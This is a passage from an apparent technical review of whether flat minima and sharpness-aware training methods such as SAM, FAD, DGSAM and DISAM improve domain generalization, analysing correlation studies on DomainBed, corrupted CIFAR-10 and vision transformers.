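| NoSAM | perturbs only the normalization layers | 5 | 70.1 |
| ESAM | perturbs a random part of the weights and uses selected examples | 10 | 70.5 |
| LookSAM | computes the second gradient every fifth step | 15 | 70.8 |
| FisherSAM | scales the perturbation by an estimate of curvature | 20 | 71.4 |
| FriendlySAM | removes the part of the perturbation shared across batches | 15 | 71.7 |

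The ranking almost exactly follows the number of settings tried. Noise could produce some of this pattern. If the scores of equally good settings vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 5 will exceed their mean by about 1.2 points on average, and the best of 20 by about 1.9.

Schapiro and Zhao did not measure sharpness, so it is unknown whether their ranking of SAM variants also follows it. They suggest that FisherSAM does well because it approximates the loss to second order, and conjecture that FriendlySAM penalizes sharpness more stably. NoSAM perturbs only a small fraction of the weights but did as well as SAM, which perturbs all of them, and this is hard to explain by flatness alone.

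Their second experiment had a better-matched baseline. In gradual domain adaptation, the network moves from source to target through a series of intermediate domains, labelling each one itself and training on those labels. For the baseline, Schapiro and Zhao set SAM's radius to zero, which leaves plain Adam, presumably with the same learning rate. SAM beat this baseline by 0.5 to 1.0 points on each dataset, and by 0.8 on average. The ranking of the SAM variants also changed. On Rotated MNIST, LookSAM reached 89.6% and K-SAM 85.1%, both well below Adam's 93.8%.

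### Penalizing the slope as well as the rise

Worst-case sharpness records only the highest loss within the radius, so it can miss a surface that is rough at a small scale. Suppose the loss has a ripple of 0.01·sin(100w). The ripple never raises the loss by more than 0.02, but its slope reaches 1. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Flatness-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization*, penalize both properties in a method called FAD:

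R⁽⁰⁾ = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ) − L(w)

R⁽¹⁾ = ρ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ‖∇L(w + δ)‖

FAD minimizes L + β[αR⁽⁰⁾ + (1 − α)R⁽¹⁾], where R⁽⁰⁾ is worst-case sharpness, also called zeroth-order flatness, R⁽¹⁾ is first-order flatness, and α and β are hyperparameters. For the ripple with ρ = 0.1, R⁽⁰⁾ is at most 0.02 and R⁽¹⁾ is 0.1.

Each FAD step uses four gradients. The first two are the same as in SAM, and their difference approximates the gradient of R⁽⁰⁾. FAD then moves the original weights a distance ρ along this difference and computes a third gradient. It moves a further ρ along the third gradient and computes a fourth. The difference between the fourth and third gradients approximates the gradient of R⁽¹⁾. With α = β = 1, FAD reduces to SAM.

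Where the loss around a minimum is quadratic, R⁽⁰⁾ = ½ρ²λ_max and R⁽¹⁾ = ρ²λ_max, so the two measures rank minima identically. The additional term matters only when the radius ρ is large enough for the loss to depart from that quadratic shape. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that FAD reached minima with smaller Hessian eigenvalues than methods that use either measure alone, and that it outperformed other optimizers on domain generalization benchmarks. They also found that Adam, DomainBed's default, was rarely the best optimizer for a dataset, even among those that do not seek flatness. A sharpness method can therefore beat ERM with Adam for reasons other than flatness.

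### Flatness within each training domain

SAM and FAD measure sharpness on the pooled training data. Several later papers argue that this is the wrong target for domain generalization, because the pooled loss can be flat at a point where the loss in each domain is steep. In *DGSAM* (2025), Song, Lee and colleagues call such a point a fake flat minimum.

Suppose there are two training domains and one weight, w, with losses |w − 1| and |w + 1|. Their average is 1 everywhere between −1 and 1, so at w = 0 the pooled sharpness for a radius of 0.1 is zero. Each domain has a worst-case sharpness of 0.1 at that point, because moving w by −0.1 raises the first loss by 0.1 and moving it by +0.1 raises the second by the same amount. The average doesn't change because the other loss falls by 0.1 in each case.

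This cancellation affects only worst-case sharpness. Average-case sharpness is a mean over random perturbations, so its value on the pooled loss always equals the mean of its values on the separate domains. In the example, all of them are zero. The pooled worst-case measure misses disagreement between the domains' slopes, which disappears when the network fits every domain. If the pooled loss is zero at w, no domain's sharpness can exceed the pooled value times the number of domains, because the loss is never negative. With three training domains, the pooled value at a fake flat minimum can then understate a domain's sharpness by at most a factor of three.

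Song and colleagues plot the loss around SAM's solution on PACS and find that it is flat on the pooled data but not in the individual domains. On DomainNet, they find that moving a ResNet-50's weights along the pooled gradient raises the loss much more in some domains than in others.

DGSAM takes one uphill step per domain, visiting the domains in a new random order at each iteration. It moves the weights along the first domain's gradient, computes the second domain's gradient at the new point, moves along that, and so on. At the end of this path, it recomputes the first domain's gradient, then updates the original weights with the rescaled sum of all the gradients. For S domains, each update requires S + 1 domain gradients, compared with 2S for SAM and S for ERM.

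Zhang, Fan and colleagues had earlier blamed SAM's failure on TerraIncognita on domains that converge at different speeds. A poorly fitted domain has a large gradient and therefore dominates the direction of SAM's uphill step. Their method, DISAM, subtracts the variance of the domain losses from the objective when it computes this step. The weight of domain i's gradient becomes

α_i − (2λ/M)·(L_i − L̄)

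where α_i is the domain's share of the examples, M is the number of domains, L̄ is the mean of the domain losses and λ is 0.1 by default. For three equally large domains with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, the weights change from 0.333 each to 0.360, 0.340 and 0.300. The uphill step therefore depends less on the worst-fitted domain, while the descent step still uses the ordinary pooled loss. DISAM also tolerates larger radii, up to 0.2 on PACS and 0.13 on OfficeHome, compared with 0.09 and 0.06 for SAM.

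*Seeking Consistent Flat Minima for Better Domain Generalization via Refining Loss Landscapes* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes self-feedback training, which changes the loss surface itself by alternating between two phases. In the feedback phase, Li and colleagues hold out some of the training domains and measure how much their loss surface differs from that of the domains in use. In the refinement phase, a second model uses this measurement to replace the hard labels, which put all the probability on one class, with soft labels that spread it over several. They report gains over SAM of 2.6% with a ResNet-50 and 1.5% with the larger ViT-B/16, averaged over the five datasets.

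Holding out a domain imitates the real test more closely than measuring sharpness on the training domains does. But soft labels also discourage overconfident outputs, and the scale of the outputs affects both loss and sharpness, so the labels could produce the gain even if flatness contributes nothing.

Song and colleagues compare most of these methods in one table of average DomainBed accuracy with a ResNet-50. The table below includes estimated gradient computations relative to ERM, with three training domains for DGSAM.

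| Method | Target of the sharpness penalty | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 1 | 63.8 |
| SAM | pooled loss | 2 | 64.5 |
| FAD | pooled loss and its slope | 4 | 65.3 |
| DISAM | pooled loss, with balanced uphill steps | 2 | 65.9 |
| SWAD | none (averages weights) | 1 | 66.9 |
| DGSAM | each domain in turn | 1.3 | 67.2 |

The methods that take account of domains beat SAM by 1.4 and 2.7 points, which gives some support to the idea that pooled flatness is not enough. However, SWAD has no sharpness penalty and ignores domain labels, yet it beats all of them except DGSAM, which leads it by only 0.3 points. The ERM figure is half a point higher than the one Cha and colleagues quoted, a larger difference than DGSAM's lead.

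### Sharpness on the unseen domain

If the argument for domain-wise flatness is right, the model should also be flat on the unseen domain. Song and colleagues measured this on DomainNet and found a sharpness of 42.46 for DGSAM and 70.59 for SAM. Zhang, Fan and colleagues plotted the loss surface on an unseen domain and found that it was flatter for DISAM than for SAM or ERM.

Sharpness measured on the unseen domain is weaker evidence than it appears. A trained model is usually not at a minimum of that domain's loss, and away from a minimum, worst-case sharpness is roughly the length of the gradient times the perturbation radius ρ. With cross-entropy loss, confident mistakes produce large gradients, so a model that makes fewer mistakes on the unseen domain will tend to have lower sharpness there, whatever the reason for its accuracy. Measuring sharpness this way also requires labelled data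 from the unseen domain.

### When flatness makes a shift worse

Ballas and Diou (2026), in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, treat disagreement between domains and curvature as separate sources of error. They assume that the K training domains are a random sample from a population of domains, and that the model will face new ones from the same population. They then ask how much higher the expected loss is than at w*, the best weights for the whole population. To leading order, the excess is

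(1/2K)·tr(H⁻¹Σ) + (σ²/2)·tr(H)

Here H is the average Hessian at w*, Σ is the covariance of the domains' gradients there, and σ is the size of random noise added to the trained weights. The first term contains the inverse of H, so flattening the loss increases the error that comes from disagreement between domains.

With a single weight of curvature h, the formula becomes s²/(2Kh) + σ²h/2, where s² is the variance of the domains' slopes. For K = 3, s = 1 and σ = 0.1, the excess is smallest near h = 5.8, at about 0.058. It is 0.172 at h = 1 and 0.108 at h = 20, so a minimum can be too flat as well as too sharp.

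The usual argument for flat minima assumes that a shift moves the minimum by a fixed distance d, which raises the loss by ½hd², where h is the curvature. In the theorem, the domains add slopes to the loss. A slope g moves the minimum by g/h, so a flatter minimum moves farther, and the excess loss is g²/(2h). Whether flatness helps depends on which description fits the shift better, and sharpness measured on the training data isn't enough to determine this.

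In the theorem, flatness helps only through the noise. With σ = 0 the second term vanishes, and nothing in the formula favours a flat minimum. The theorem also assumes curvature in every direction, which fails for the two-weight network because its loss is constant along the curve uv = 1. Finally, it drops terms that shrink as K grows, and these may not be negligible on PACS, which has only three training domains in each run.

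Ballas and Diou built SAGE on this analysis. Its uphill step scales all the main directions in each layer's gradient to equal size, and it adds more noise to the descent step when the domains' gradients disagree. They report a new state of the art on DomainBed. Because SAGE makes two changes, we can't tell from its overall score how much of the gain is due to flatness.

### Adapting to a new domain from a few examples

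Flatness could also help by making a model easier to adapt. In cross-domain few-shot learning, a model trains on a source domain and then receives a few labelled examples from a new one. *Adapter Naturally Serves as Decoupler for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies SAM to one component of a network that labels every pixel of an image. The paper argues that SAM keeps this component from learning too much detail about the source domain, which makes later fine-tuning easier. The bound it cites in support covers only new data from the training distribution.

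*Random Registers for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2025) starts from the view that sharper minima are more vulnerable to domain gaps, and compares methods by their worst-case sharpness when different parts of the network are perturbed. Success in this setting would support a claim about fine-tuning, but it would be weaker evidence about a model that has to work on the new domain without further training.

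### What SAM changes besides sharpness

If SAM beats ERM on shifted data under equal tuning, the result is evidence for the method claim, at least on that benchmark. It doesn't establish that lower sharpness caused the gain, because SAM changes the trained network in other ways. Among the studies Schapiro and Zhao cite, Wen and colleagues found in 2023 that the flatness of the final solution does not fully account for SAM's benefit even on in-distribution data. Others found that SAM produces features of lower rank with fewer active ReLU units, learns features in a more balanced way, resists mislabelled examples and avoids some harmful overfitting.

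SAM may do better under shift because it learns more balanced features, not because it finds flatter minima. Suppose ERM learns to recognize dogs mostly by fur texture, while SAM learns texture and outline about equally. Pencil sketches have no fur texture, so the SAM network would do better on them even if the two networks were equally flat. If this explanation is right, SAM should give little or no gain when the training images offer only one useful feature.

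The TerraIncognita results show why the sharpness of each trained model has to be measured. ERM beat SAM at every radius, but Zhang, Fan and colleagues argue that SAM ended in a sharp minimum because the slowest domain misdirected its uphill steps. If so, SAM failed to find a flat minimum, and the result isn't evidence against flatness, because it doesn't test the link between flatness and accuracy.

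## Correlation studies on domain-generalization benchmarks and corrupted images

Another way to test the link between flatness and OOD performance is to train many models by ordinary methods, measure the sharpness of each, and check whether the flatter ones do better on shifted data. This avoids the problem with SAM on TerraIncognita, because the test doesn't depend on a training method finding flat minima. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, found almost no relation between sharpness and error on unseen domains. Nakai and colleagues found that sharper networks have larger generalization gaps on corrupted images, but the first version of their paper, from February 2026, reported the opposite for PACS and VLCS.

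### 12,000 ERM models on three datasets

Vedantam and colleagues trained about 12,000 image classifiers with ERM on PACS, VLCS and Rotated MNIST, using the DomainBed code. The Rotated MNIST classifiers were small convolutional networks with 386,000 weights, and the others were residual networks with 25 million. For each dataset and choice of training domains, they drew 100 random settings of the batch size, learning rate and weight decay, plus dropout for the residual networks. They trained each network for 5,000 steps and used the final weights.

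Rotated MNIST is easy under the usual protocol. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report an average ERM accuracy of 98.0% on the held-out angle, so there is little difference between models to predict. The study also included harder cases, such as training on angles from 30° to 75° and testing on 0° and 15°.

Vedantam and colleagues tested which quantities predict a model's error on the unseen domain. The candidates included source validation error (the error on held-out images from the training domains), sharpness, and several measures of how a model responds to the target images. Some of these measures need unlabelled images from the target domain, so they used half of the target images to compute them and the other half to measure the error.

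They scored each measure with Spearman's rho, the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks, computed separately for each combination of dataset and domains and then averaged. When a measure had several variants, they kept the one with the highest correlation. They also flipped signs where necessary so that every measure correlated positively with target error.

The second column of the table gives rho for each measure alone. The last two columns come from a regression that predicts target error as α·(source validation error) + β·(measure). One column uses a single pair of coefficients for all datasets and domains, and the other uses a separate pair for each combination.

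| Measure | Alone | With source error, shared coefficients | With source error, separate coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation error | 0.712 | | |
| Sharpness | 0.117 | 0.710 | 0.713 |
| Entropy on target images | 0.734 | 0.777 | 0.812 |
| Entropy on source images | 0.598 | 0.712 | 0.705 |
| Fisher alignment | 0.441 | 0.092 | 0.727 |
| Input sensitivity (Jacobian norm) | 0.420 | 0.762 | 0.834 |
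| Maximum mean discrepancy, Gaussian | 0.283 | 0.560 | 0.829 |
| Divergence between domains (HΔH, single source) | 0.154 | 0.336 | 0.772 |

Sharpness has one of the lowest correlations in the study, with a Spearman's rho of 0.117. For weak relations, rho is about one and a half times Kendall's tau, so this corresponds to a tau of roughly 0.08. At that level, sharpness orders about 54 of every 100 pairs of models correctly, compared with 50 by guessing. This is the result for the best sharpness variant, so a typical variant would have done no better. Because of the sign flips, it measures the strength of the relation but not whether the sharper models had higher or lower error.

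Sharpness adds almost no predictive value to source validation error either. The combined correlation is 0.710 with shared coefficients and 0.713 with separate ones, compared with 0.712 for source error alone. Adding entropy on source images lowers the correlation to 0.705 even with separate coefficients, so differences of this size are probably noise.

Sharpness looks somewhat better when scored by R² instead of rank correlation. A regression on sharpness alone explains 21% of the variance in target error, compared with 61% for source validation error. A few very sharp models with very high error could account for the better score, because they affect R² more than rank correlation.

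The SWAD bound adds a measure of the shift to the worst training loss near the solution. The divergence in the table is a related measure from older theory by Ben-David and colleagues, based on how well a classifier can tell source examples from target examples using the network's features. Its correlation of 0.154 is about as weak as that of sharpness, so neither measure was much use for ranking these models.

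### Fisher information, entropy and maximum mean discrepancy

Fisher information measures how much a network's output probabilities change when its weights change. If h_i(x) is the probability that the network assigns to class i, the Fisher information matrix is

F = E[Σ_i (1/h_i(x)) · ∇h_i(x) ∇h_i(x)ᵀ]

where the gradients are with respect to the weights and the mean is over inputs x. It needs no labels.

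Fisher information, F, is closely related to curvature. For a two-class model with one weight and output probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), F and the second derivative of the cross-entropy loss both equal x²p(1 − p). In a deeper network, the Hessian has an additional term that disappears when the predicted probabilities match the labels. The trace of F is therefore close to the trace of the Hessian on training data that the network fits well, and the Hessian's trace determines average-case sharpness at small radii.

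The measure in the table compares F on the source images with F on the target images, rather than measuring the size of F. It tests whether the network is most sensitive to the same weight directions in both. Vedantam and colleagues expect models in which these directions align well to do better on the target, but because the signs were flipped, 0.441 gives only the strength of the relation, not its direction.

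Alignment can reveal a problem that source sharpness misses. In the two-feature example from the section on bounds, source sharpness is the same for every w₂, but comparing the curvature on the two domains would show that the target loss depends on a direction that the training data does not constrain.

Fisher alignment correlated positively on all three datasets, at 0.585 on Rotated MNIST, 0.368 on VLCS and 0.212 on PACS. But its values don't seem comparable between datasets. With shared coefficients, adding it to source validation error reduced the correlation from 0.712 to 0.092.

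Predictive entropy measures how unsure the network is. For one image it is −Σ_i h_i log h_i, where h_i is the predicted probability of class i. This gives 0.06 for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.67 for 0.6 and 0.4. Average entropy on unlabelled target images was the best single predictor of target error, with a score of 0.734. Its advantage over source validation error comes entirely from Rotated MNIST, where it scored 0.853 against 0.744. Source validation error was the better predictor on VLCS (0.625 against 0.557) and PACS (0.732 against 0.662).

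Entropy also distinguishes between targets. Networks trained on digits rotated by 30° to 75° are more confident (lower entropy) and more accurate on digits at 15° than at 0°. Their source validation error is the same for both targets.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two sets of examples. With a similarity function k, such as a Gaussian of the distance between two examples, its square is

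MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2·E[k(x, z)]

for source examples x, x′ and target examples z, z′. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. Alone it correlates weakly with target error, at 0.283, but it reaches 0.829 in combination with source error when each dataset and set of domains has its own coefficients. Fitting those coefficients requires labelled target data, so this result can guide theory but is not a method for choosing a model. Vedantam and colleagues say that this was their aim.

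Input sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes, is less dependable than its average correlation suggests. The correlation was 0.83 on Rotated MNIST but about zero on PACS and VLCS.

All the models used ERM, so the study doesn't test whether methods such as SWAD help. The random settings also produced models of very different quality, which source validation error alone ranks well. Sharpness might do better among models with nearly equal validation error, where a user would most need another measure.

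### How the granulated score and the sign-error test work

Nakai and colleagues trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10: a three-layer network (SimpleCNN), a 32-layer residual network (ResNetV2-32) and Network in Network (NiN). They tested the networks on clean images, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P, a set of short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. The researchers computed 40 measures for each network, 12 of which they class as sharpness measures.

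Their target is a generalization gap, measured from either training accuracy or clean test accuracy down to accuracy on the shifted images.

Their granulated score, which comes from a 2020 benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, averages Kendall's tau over groups of networks that differ in one hyperparameter, so that large differences between, say, deep and shallow networks don't dominate it:

Ψ = (1/|S|) Σ_s τ_s

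Here τ_s is Kendall's tau between the measure and the gap in group s, and |S| is the number of groups. A positive Ψ for a sharpness measure means sharper networks tend to have larger gaps.

The NiN grid has 432 combinations of optimizer, learning rate, batch size, dropout, depth, width and weight decay. Varying only the learning rate gives 144 groups of three networks, and varying each hyperparameter in turn gives 1,296 groups in total. More than three quarters of the 1,296 groups contain just two networks, for which tau can only be 1, −1 or 0. Since every group counts equally, the learning rate contributes only a ninth of Ψ, and a measure can have a high Ψ while failing on the learning rate.

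The sign-error test looks for such failures. It takes two settings that differ in one hyperparameter, with several runs of each from different random seeds, and compares every run i of one setting with every run j of the other. With μ for the measure and g for the gap,

ℓ_ij = ½[1 − sign(μ_i − μ_j)·sign(g_i − g_j)]

SE = Σ w_ij ℓ_ij / Σ w_ij

The error ℓ_ij is 0 if the measure and the gap rank the two runs in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and ½ for a tie. With five runs per setting and equal weights, a measure that gets 20 of the 25 comparisons right has a sign-error of 0.2. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

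The weights w_ij reduce the influence of comparisons that chance could reverse. The weight cannot exceed 0.5. For 10,000 test images, it is 0.46 if the gaps differ by 3 percentage points and 0 if they differ by 1 point. As printed, the formula gives nearly full weight to differences close to zero, which is presumably a mistake.

The test reports the whole distribution of sign-errors for each hyperparameter rather than a single average. For NiN on CIFAR-10-C, many measures performed close to chance or worse when the learning rate varied, and some pairs of settings were badly misordered. Errors were lower when weight decay varied, including for several sharpness measures.

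### Sharpness on corrupted CIFAR-10 images

The sharpness measures differ in how they perturb the weights. The basic one is the average rise in loss after a single uphill step of fixed length on each batch, as in SAM. A second measure repeats this at several radii and takes the largest rise per unit of radius. Nakai and colleagues call it adaptive sharpness, but it doesn't scale perturbations to each weight's size, so "multi-radius sharpness" is a better name. The measure closest to adaptive sharpness in the usual sense adds random noise to each weight in proportion to its size and takes the largest rise over several samples. None of the measures normalizes the logits.

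The table gives Ψ for the eight measures based directly on perturbations, gradients or curvature, averaged over the three networks.

| Measure | Train − clean test | Train − CIFAR-10-C | Train − CIFAR-10-P | Clean test − CIFAR-10-C | Clean test − CIFAR-10-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One uphill step | 0.125 | 0.190 | 0.292 | 0.092 | 0.157 |
| Multi-radius | 0.194 | 0.143 | 0.237 | 0.055 | 0.084 |
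| Noise scaled to each weight | 0.172 | 0.173 | 0.266 | 0.060 | 0.108 |
| Noise scaled by layer, times weight length | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Noise scaled by layer, times distance from initialization | 0.153 | 0.208 | 0.292 | 0.090 | 0.127 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 0.025 | 0.171 | 0.241 | 0.111 | 0.188 |
| Hessian trace | 0.034 | 0.169 | 0.247 | 0.112 | 0.189 |
| Squared gradients (flatness proxy) | −0.012 | 0.174 | 0.241 | 0.136 | 0.221 |

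All eight correlations are positive on both shifted test sets, so sharper networks tended to have larger gaps. Every correlation is stronger on CIFAR-10-P than on clean test images, and five of the eight are clearly stronger on CIFAR-10-C. The correlations are modest, though. A Ψ of 0.19 means that the measure orders about 60% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties.

The other four measures in the sharpness family are PAC-Bayes bounds, which combine the error under weight noise with a penalty for the length of the weights or their distance from a starting point. They scored between −0.138 and 0.036 on CIFAR-10-C. One of them has exactly the same scores as weight length in every column, so it carries no information about sharpness in this study.

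Much of the apparent strengthening of the correlation under corruption comes from NiN. For NiN, the one-step measure's correlation rises from −0.04 on clean images to 0.31 on CIFAR-10-C, while its average over the other two networks, SimpleCNN and ResNetV2-32, falls from 0.21 to 0.13. Averages over the whole sharpness family follow the same pattern on CIFAR-10-C, falling slightly for those two networks, but they rise on CIFAR-10-P. NiN is the only network whose depth and width varied, so its groups include comparisons that the others lack.

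The gap between training and shifted test accuracy consists of the drop from training to clean test accuracy and the drop from clean to shifted test accuracy. Removing the first drop from the gap roughly halves its correlation with the one-step measure, from 0.190 to 0.092 on CIFAR-10-C and from 0.292 to 0.157 on CIFAR-10-P. About half of the measure's apparent link with shift therefore comes from ordinary overfitting.

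The remaining relation on CIFAR-10-C depends on which hyperparameter varies. When weight decay varies, the one-step measure has a score of 0.25 against the drop from clean to corrupted accuracy. When the learning rate varies, its score is −0.08, and the other seven measures in the table also have slightly negative scores. Among networks that differ only in learning rate, the sharper ones lost slightly less accuracy under corruption.

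The range of corruptions is also narrow, since the main correlation analysis for CIFAR-10-P uses only Gaussian noise at one severity. This noise may favor sharpness measures, because adding noise to the input affects the first layer much as changing its weights does. Results might differ for blur or a change of background.

### Choosing a network by its sharpness

Nakai and colleagues also tested whether a measure can be used to pick a network with a small gap. They formed 26 sets of candidate networks, each with one architecture, one sweep of settings and one shifted test set. They used each measure to select one network per set from source data alone. Normalized regret is the selected network's gap minus the smallest gap in the set, divided by the difference between the largest and smallest gaps. If the gaps in a set run from 20 to 40 points and the selected network has a gap of 23, its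 regret is 3/20 = 0.15.

| Selection rule | Mean normalized regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-scaled noise, times distance from initialization | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 |
| Norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input | 0.135 | 0.088–0.189 |
| One uphill step | 0.144 | 0.097–0.196 |
| Clean validation accuracy | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 |
| Training loss | 0.195 | 0.122–0.275 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 |

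Sharpness is much better than a random choice here, but its lead over validation accuracy is small and the intervals overlap widely. The intervals also don't account for the architectures and training runs that the candidates share. The analysis excludes networks with a training loss above 0.01, a threshold that Nakai and colleagues did not fix in advance.

A more serious problem is that a small gap does not imply high accuracy, and Nakai and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not establish which network to deploy. Validation accuracy might well be better than sharpness for choosing the network that is most accurate on corrupted images, but the selection test does not measure this.

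### The reversal on PACS and VLCS

The February version of the paper by Nakai and colleagues also included PACS and VLCS, using a pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the source domains. On these two datasets, most sharpness measures correlated negatively with the gap on the unseen domain, the reverse of their correlation on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, so flatter networks tended to have larger gaps. Multi-radius sharpness, however, kept its positive correlation.

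This result is less secure than those on CIFAR-10. The grid gives about 48 runs per dataset with a single random seed. For 48 independent models with no true relation, tau has a standard error of about 0.10, so values between −0.2 and 0.2 could easily arise by chance. The reviewed version of the paper leaves out PACS and VLCS and limits its conclusions to the CIFAR-10 test sets, with the caveat that these conclusions are not evidence about natural shifts or larger datasets.

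The two settings differ in training setup as well as type of shift, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the shift from that of the setup. The CIFAR-10 networks are small and trained from scratch, while the ResNet-50 starts from pretrained weights, which may affect both its sharpness and its accuracy on new domains.

The larger study offers some indirect support for a change of sign. Vedantam and colleagues list seven measures whose correlation with target error reliably has the same sign on all three of their datasets, and sharpness is not one of them. The average correlation for sharpness is 0.117, which could combine a positive correlation on Rotated MNIST with a negative one elsewhere. They trained about 3,000 models each for PACS and VLCS and compared sharpness with target error instead of a gap, so their average gives no reason to expect a strong relation in either direction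 on photographs and drawings.

Both studies are correlational, so a hyperparameter such as the learning rate could affect sharpness and performance separately. The February version includes a check for this based on conditional mutual information, which is how much information a measure gives about which of two networks has the larger gap once some of their hyperparameters are known. A value of zero means the measure adds no information beyond those hyperparameters.

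Nakai and colleagues ran this check only on the CIFAR-10 networks, so it can't show whether the hyperparameters explain the reversal on PACS and VLCS. Even a high value would not show that flatness causes a smaller gap, because two networks with the same hyperparameters can still differ in the scale of their logits, which changes their sharpness without changing any predicted class.

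## Correlation studies on transformers and fine-tuned pretrained models

Vedantam et al. and Nakai et al. studied convolutional networks. Nearly all current language models and many image models are transformers, which split the input into pieces (words or image patches) and use a mechanism called attention to set how much each piece influences the others. Practitioners rarely train these models from scratch. They take a model pretrained on a large dataset and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for their task.

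Andriushchenko and colleagues measured sharpness in several pools of transformers, some trained from scratch and some fine-tuned. Flatter models did not reliably do better on shifted data in any pool, and in some pools sharper models did better.

### The measure and the two hypotheses

Their main measure is worst-case adaptive sharpness with a separate limit on each weight. It is the largest rise in training loss over all perturbations that satisfy

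|δ_i| ≤ ρ·|w_i| for every weight i

At ρ = 0.002, a weight of 0.5 can move only between 0.499 and 0.501. They compute the measure on 2,048 training examples split into eight batches. For average-case sharpness, they draw each weight's change at random from the allowed range.

The adaptive correction matters for transformers because their weights can be rescaled in several ways with little or no change to the outputs. Each attention layer multiplies a query matrix by a key matrix, so doubling one and halving the other changes neither the outputs nor the adaptive sharpness. The same rescaling of the two layers around a GELU, a smooth version of ReLU common in transformers, preserves the function only approximately.

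A low Kendall's tau is evidence against the strong hypothesis, that sharpness and generalization are highly correlated, but not necessarily against the weak one, that the flattest models generalize well. Suppose the ten flattest of 50 models have the ten lowest errors, and sharpness and error are uncorrelated within each group. Tau is then only about 0.33, but the flattest model still generalizes well. A single very flat model with a high error would be a counterexample to the weak hypothesis, whatever the value of tau.

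### Vision transformers trained on ImageNet

The first pool consists of 56 vision transformers that Steiner and colleagues trained from scratch on ImageNet. All use the ViT-B/16 architecture, which cuts an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The models cover every combination of seven levels of data augmentation, two levels of weight decay, and two learning rates for a final round of training, each with and without dropout and stochastic depth. Dropout switches off random units during training, and stochastic depth skips random layers. Test error on ImageNet varies from 21.8% to 37.2%, a wide enough range to test how well a measure predicts error.

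The table gives Kendall's tau between worst-case adaptive sharpness and test error at ρ = 0.002, for this pool and two others. A positive value means flatter models tended to have lower error. ObjectNet is a set of object photographs collected to control for biases in ordinary photo collections.

| Models | Logit normalization | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
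| 56 ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet only | yes | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| | no | −0.42 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.41 | −0.45 |
| 54 ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | yes | −0.48 | −0.46 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.44 |
| | no | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.11 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| 72 ViT-B/32, pretrained as CLIP | yes | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| | no | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.18 | −0.58 | −0.51 |

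For pools of this size, tau has a standard error of 0.08 to 0.09 if there is no true relation and the models are independent, so values within about 0.18 of zero could be due to chance.

With logit normalization, sharpness barely predicted error in the first pool. It separated the models into two clusters, those with dropout and stochastic depth and those without, but neither cluster had consistently lower error. Within each cluster, models with higher weight decay fairly consistently had lower error on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, but sharpness did not reflect this.

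Without logit normalization, the flattest models tended to have the highest error on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. The scale of the outputs could explain this. A model that has overfitted its training images is very confident about them, which lowers both its loss and its sharpness on those images while its test error stays high. The correlation disappeared after normalization, which fits this explanation.

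In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) report that weight decay, data augmentation and even SAM often lead to sharper minima, sometimes with better generalization and robustness. This is another reason to expect regularization to disturb the ranking. They argue that sharpness depends on the function a network has learned. In their synthetic classification tasks, a tighter boundary between the classes made the minimum sharper even when the model generalized perfectly.

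### The one favourable measure

Average-case sharpness with logit normalization correlated much better with error in the first pool. At ρ = 0.05, its tau was 0.46 on ImageNet, 0.38 on ImageNet-R, 0.42 on ImageNet-Sketch, 0.31 on ImageNet-A and 0.39 on ObjectNet. The values barely changed at radii of 0.1 and 0.2. A tau of 0.38 means that the flatter model had the lower error in 69% of pairs.

This is the best evidence for flatness in the study, but it is not reflected in the overall conclusion that no setting supports either hypothesis. The flattest models had low error on ImageNet and on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set collected to match the original. On each of the other shifted sets, however, some flat models had larger errors, so the weak hypothesis fails where it would be most useful. The correlations are also no stronger on shifted data than on ImageNet, contrary to Cha and colleagues'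 conjecture that flat minima have a larger advantage under domain shift.

The result did not hold for the second pool in the table. Its 54 models have the same architecture, but Steiner and colleagues pretrained them on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, before fine-tuning them on ImageNet. For these models, the same average-case measure had a tau of −0.11 on ImageNet and between −0.06 and −0.11 on the four shifted sets. Normalizing worst-case sharpness moved its tau from clearly negative to about zero in the first pool, but from about zero to clearly negative in the second.

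When Andriushchenko and colleagues combined the two pools of models, those pretrained on ImageNet-21k had lower error but much higher worst-case sharpness than the other models. Their normalized average-case sharpness was about the same or higher. Sharpness therefore did not reflect the benefit of better pretraining, which can affect accuracy more than the choice of training settings.

### CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet

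The third pool starts from a version of CLIP with larger patches (ViT-B/32), pretrained on captioned web images. Wortsman and colleagues had fine-tuned it on ImageNet 71 times, with randomly chosen learning rate, number of epochs, weight decay, label smoothing and augmentation. Andriushchenko and colleagues added the original model, for a total of 72. Many people now build image classifiers in a similar way.

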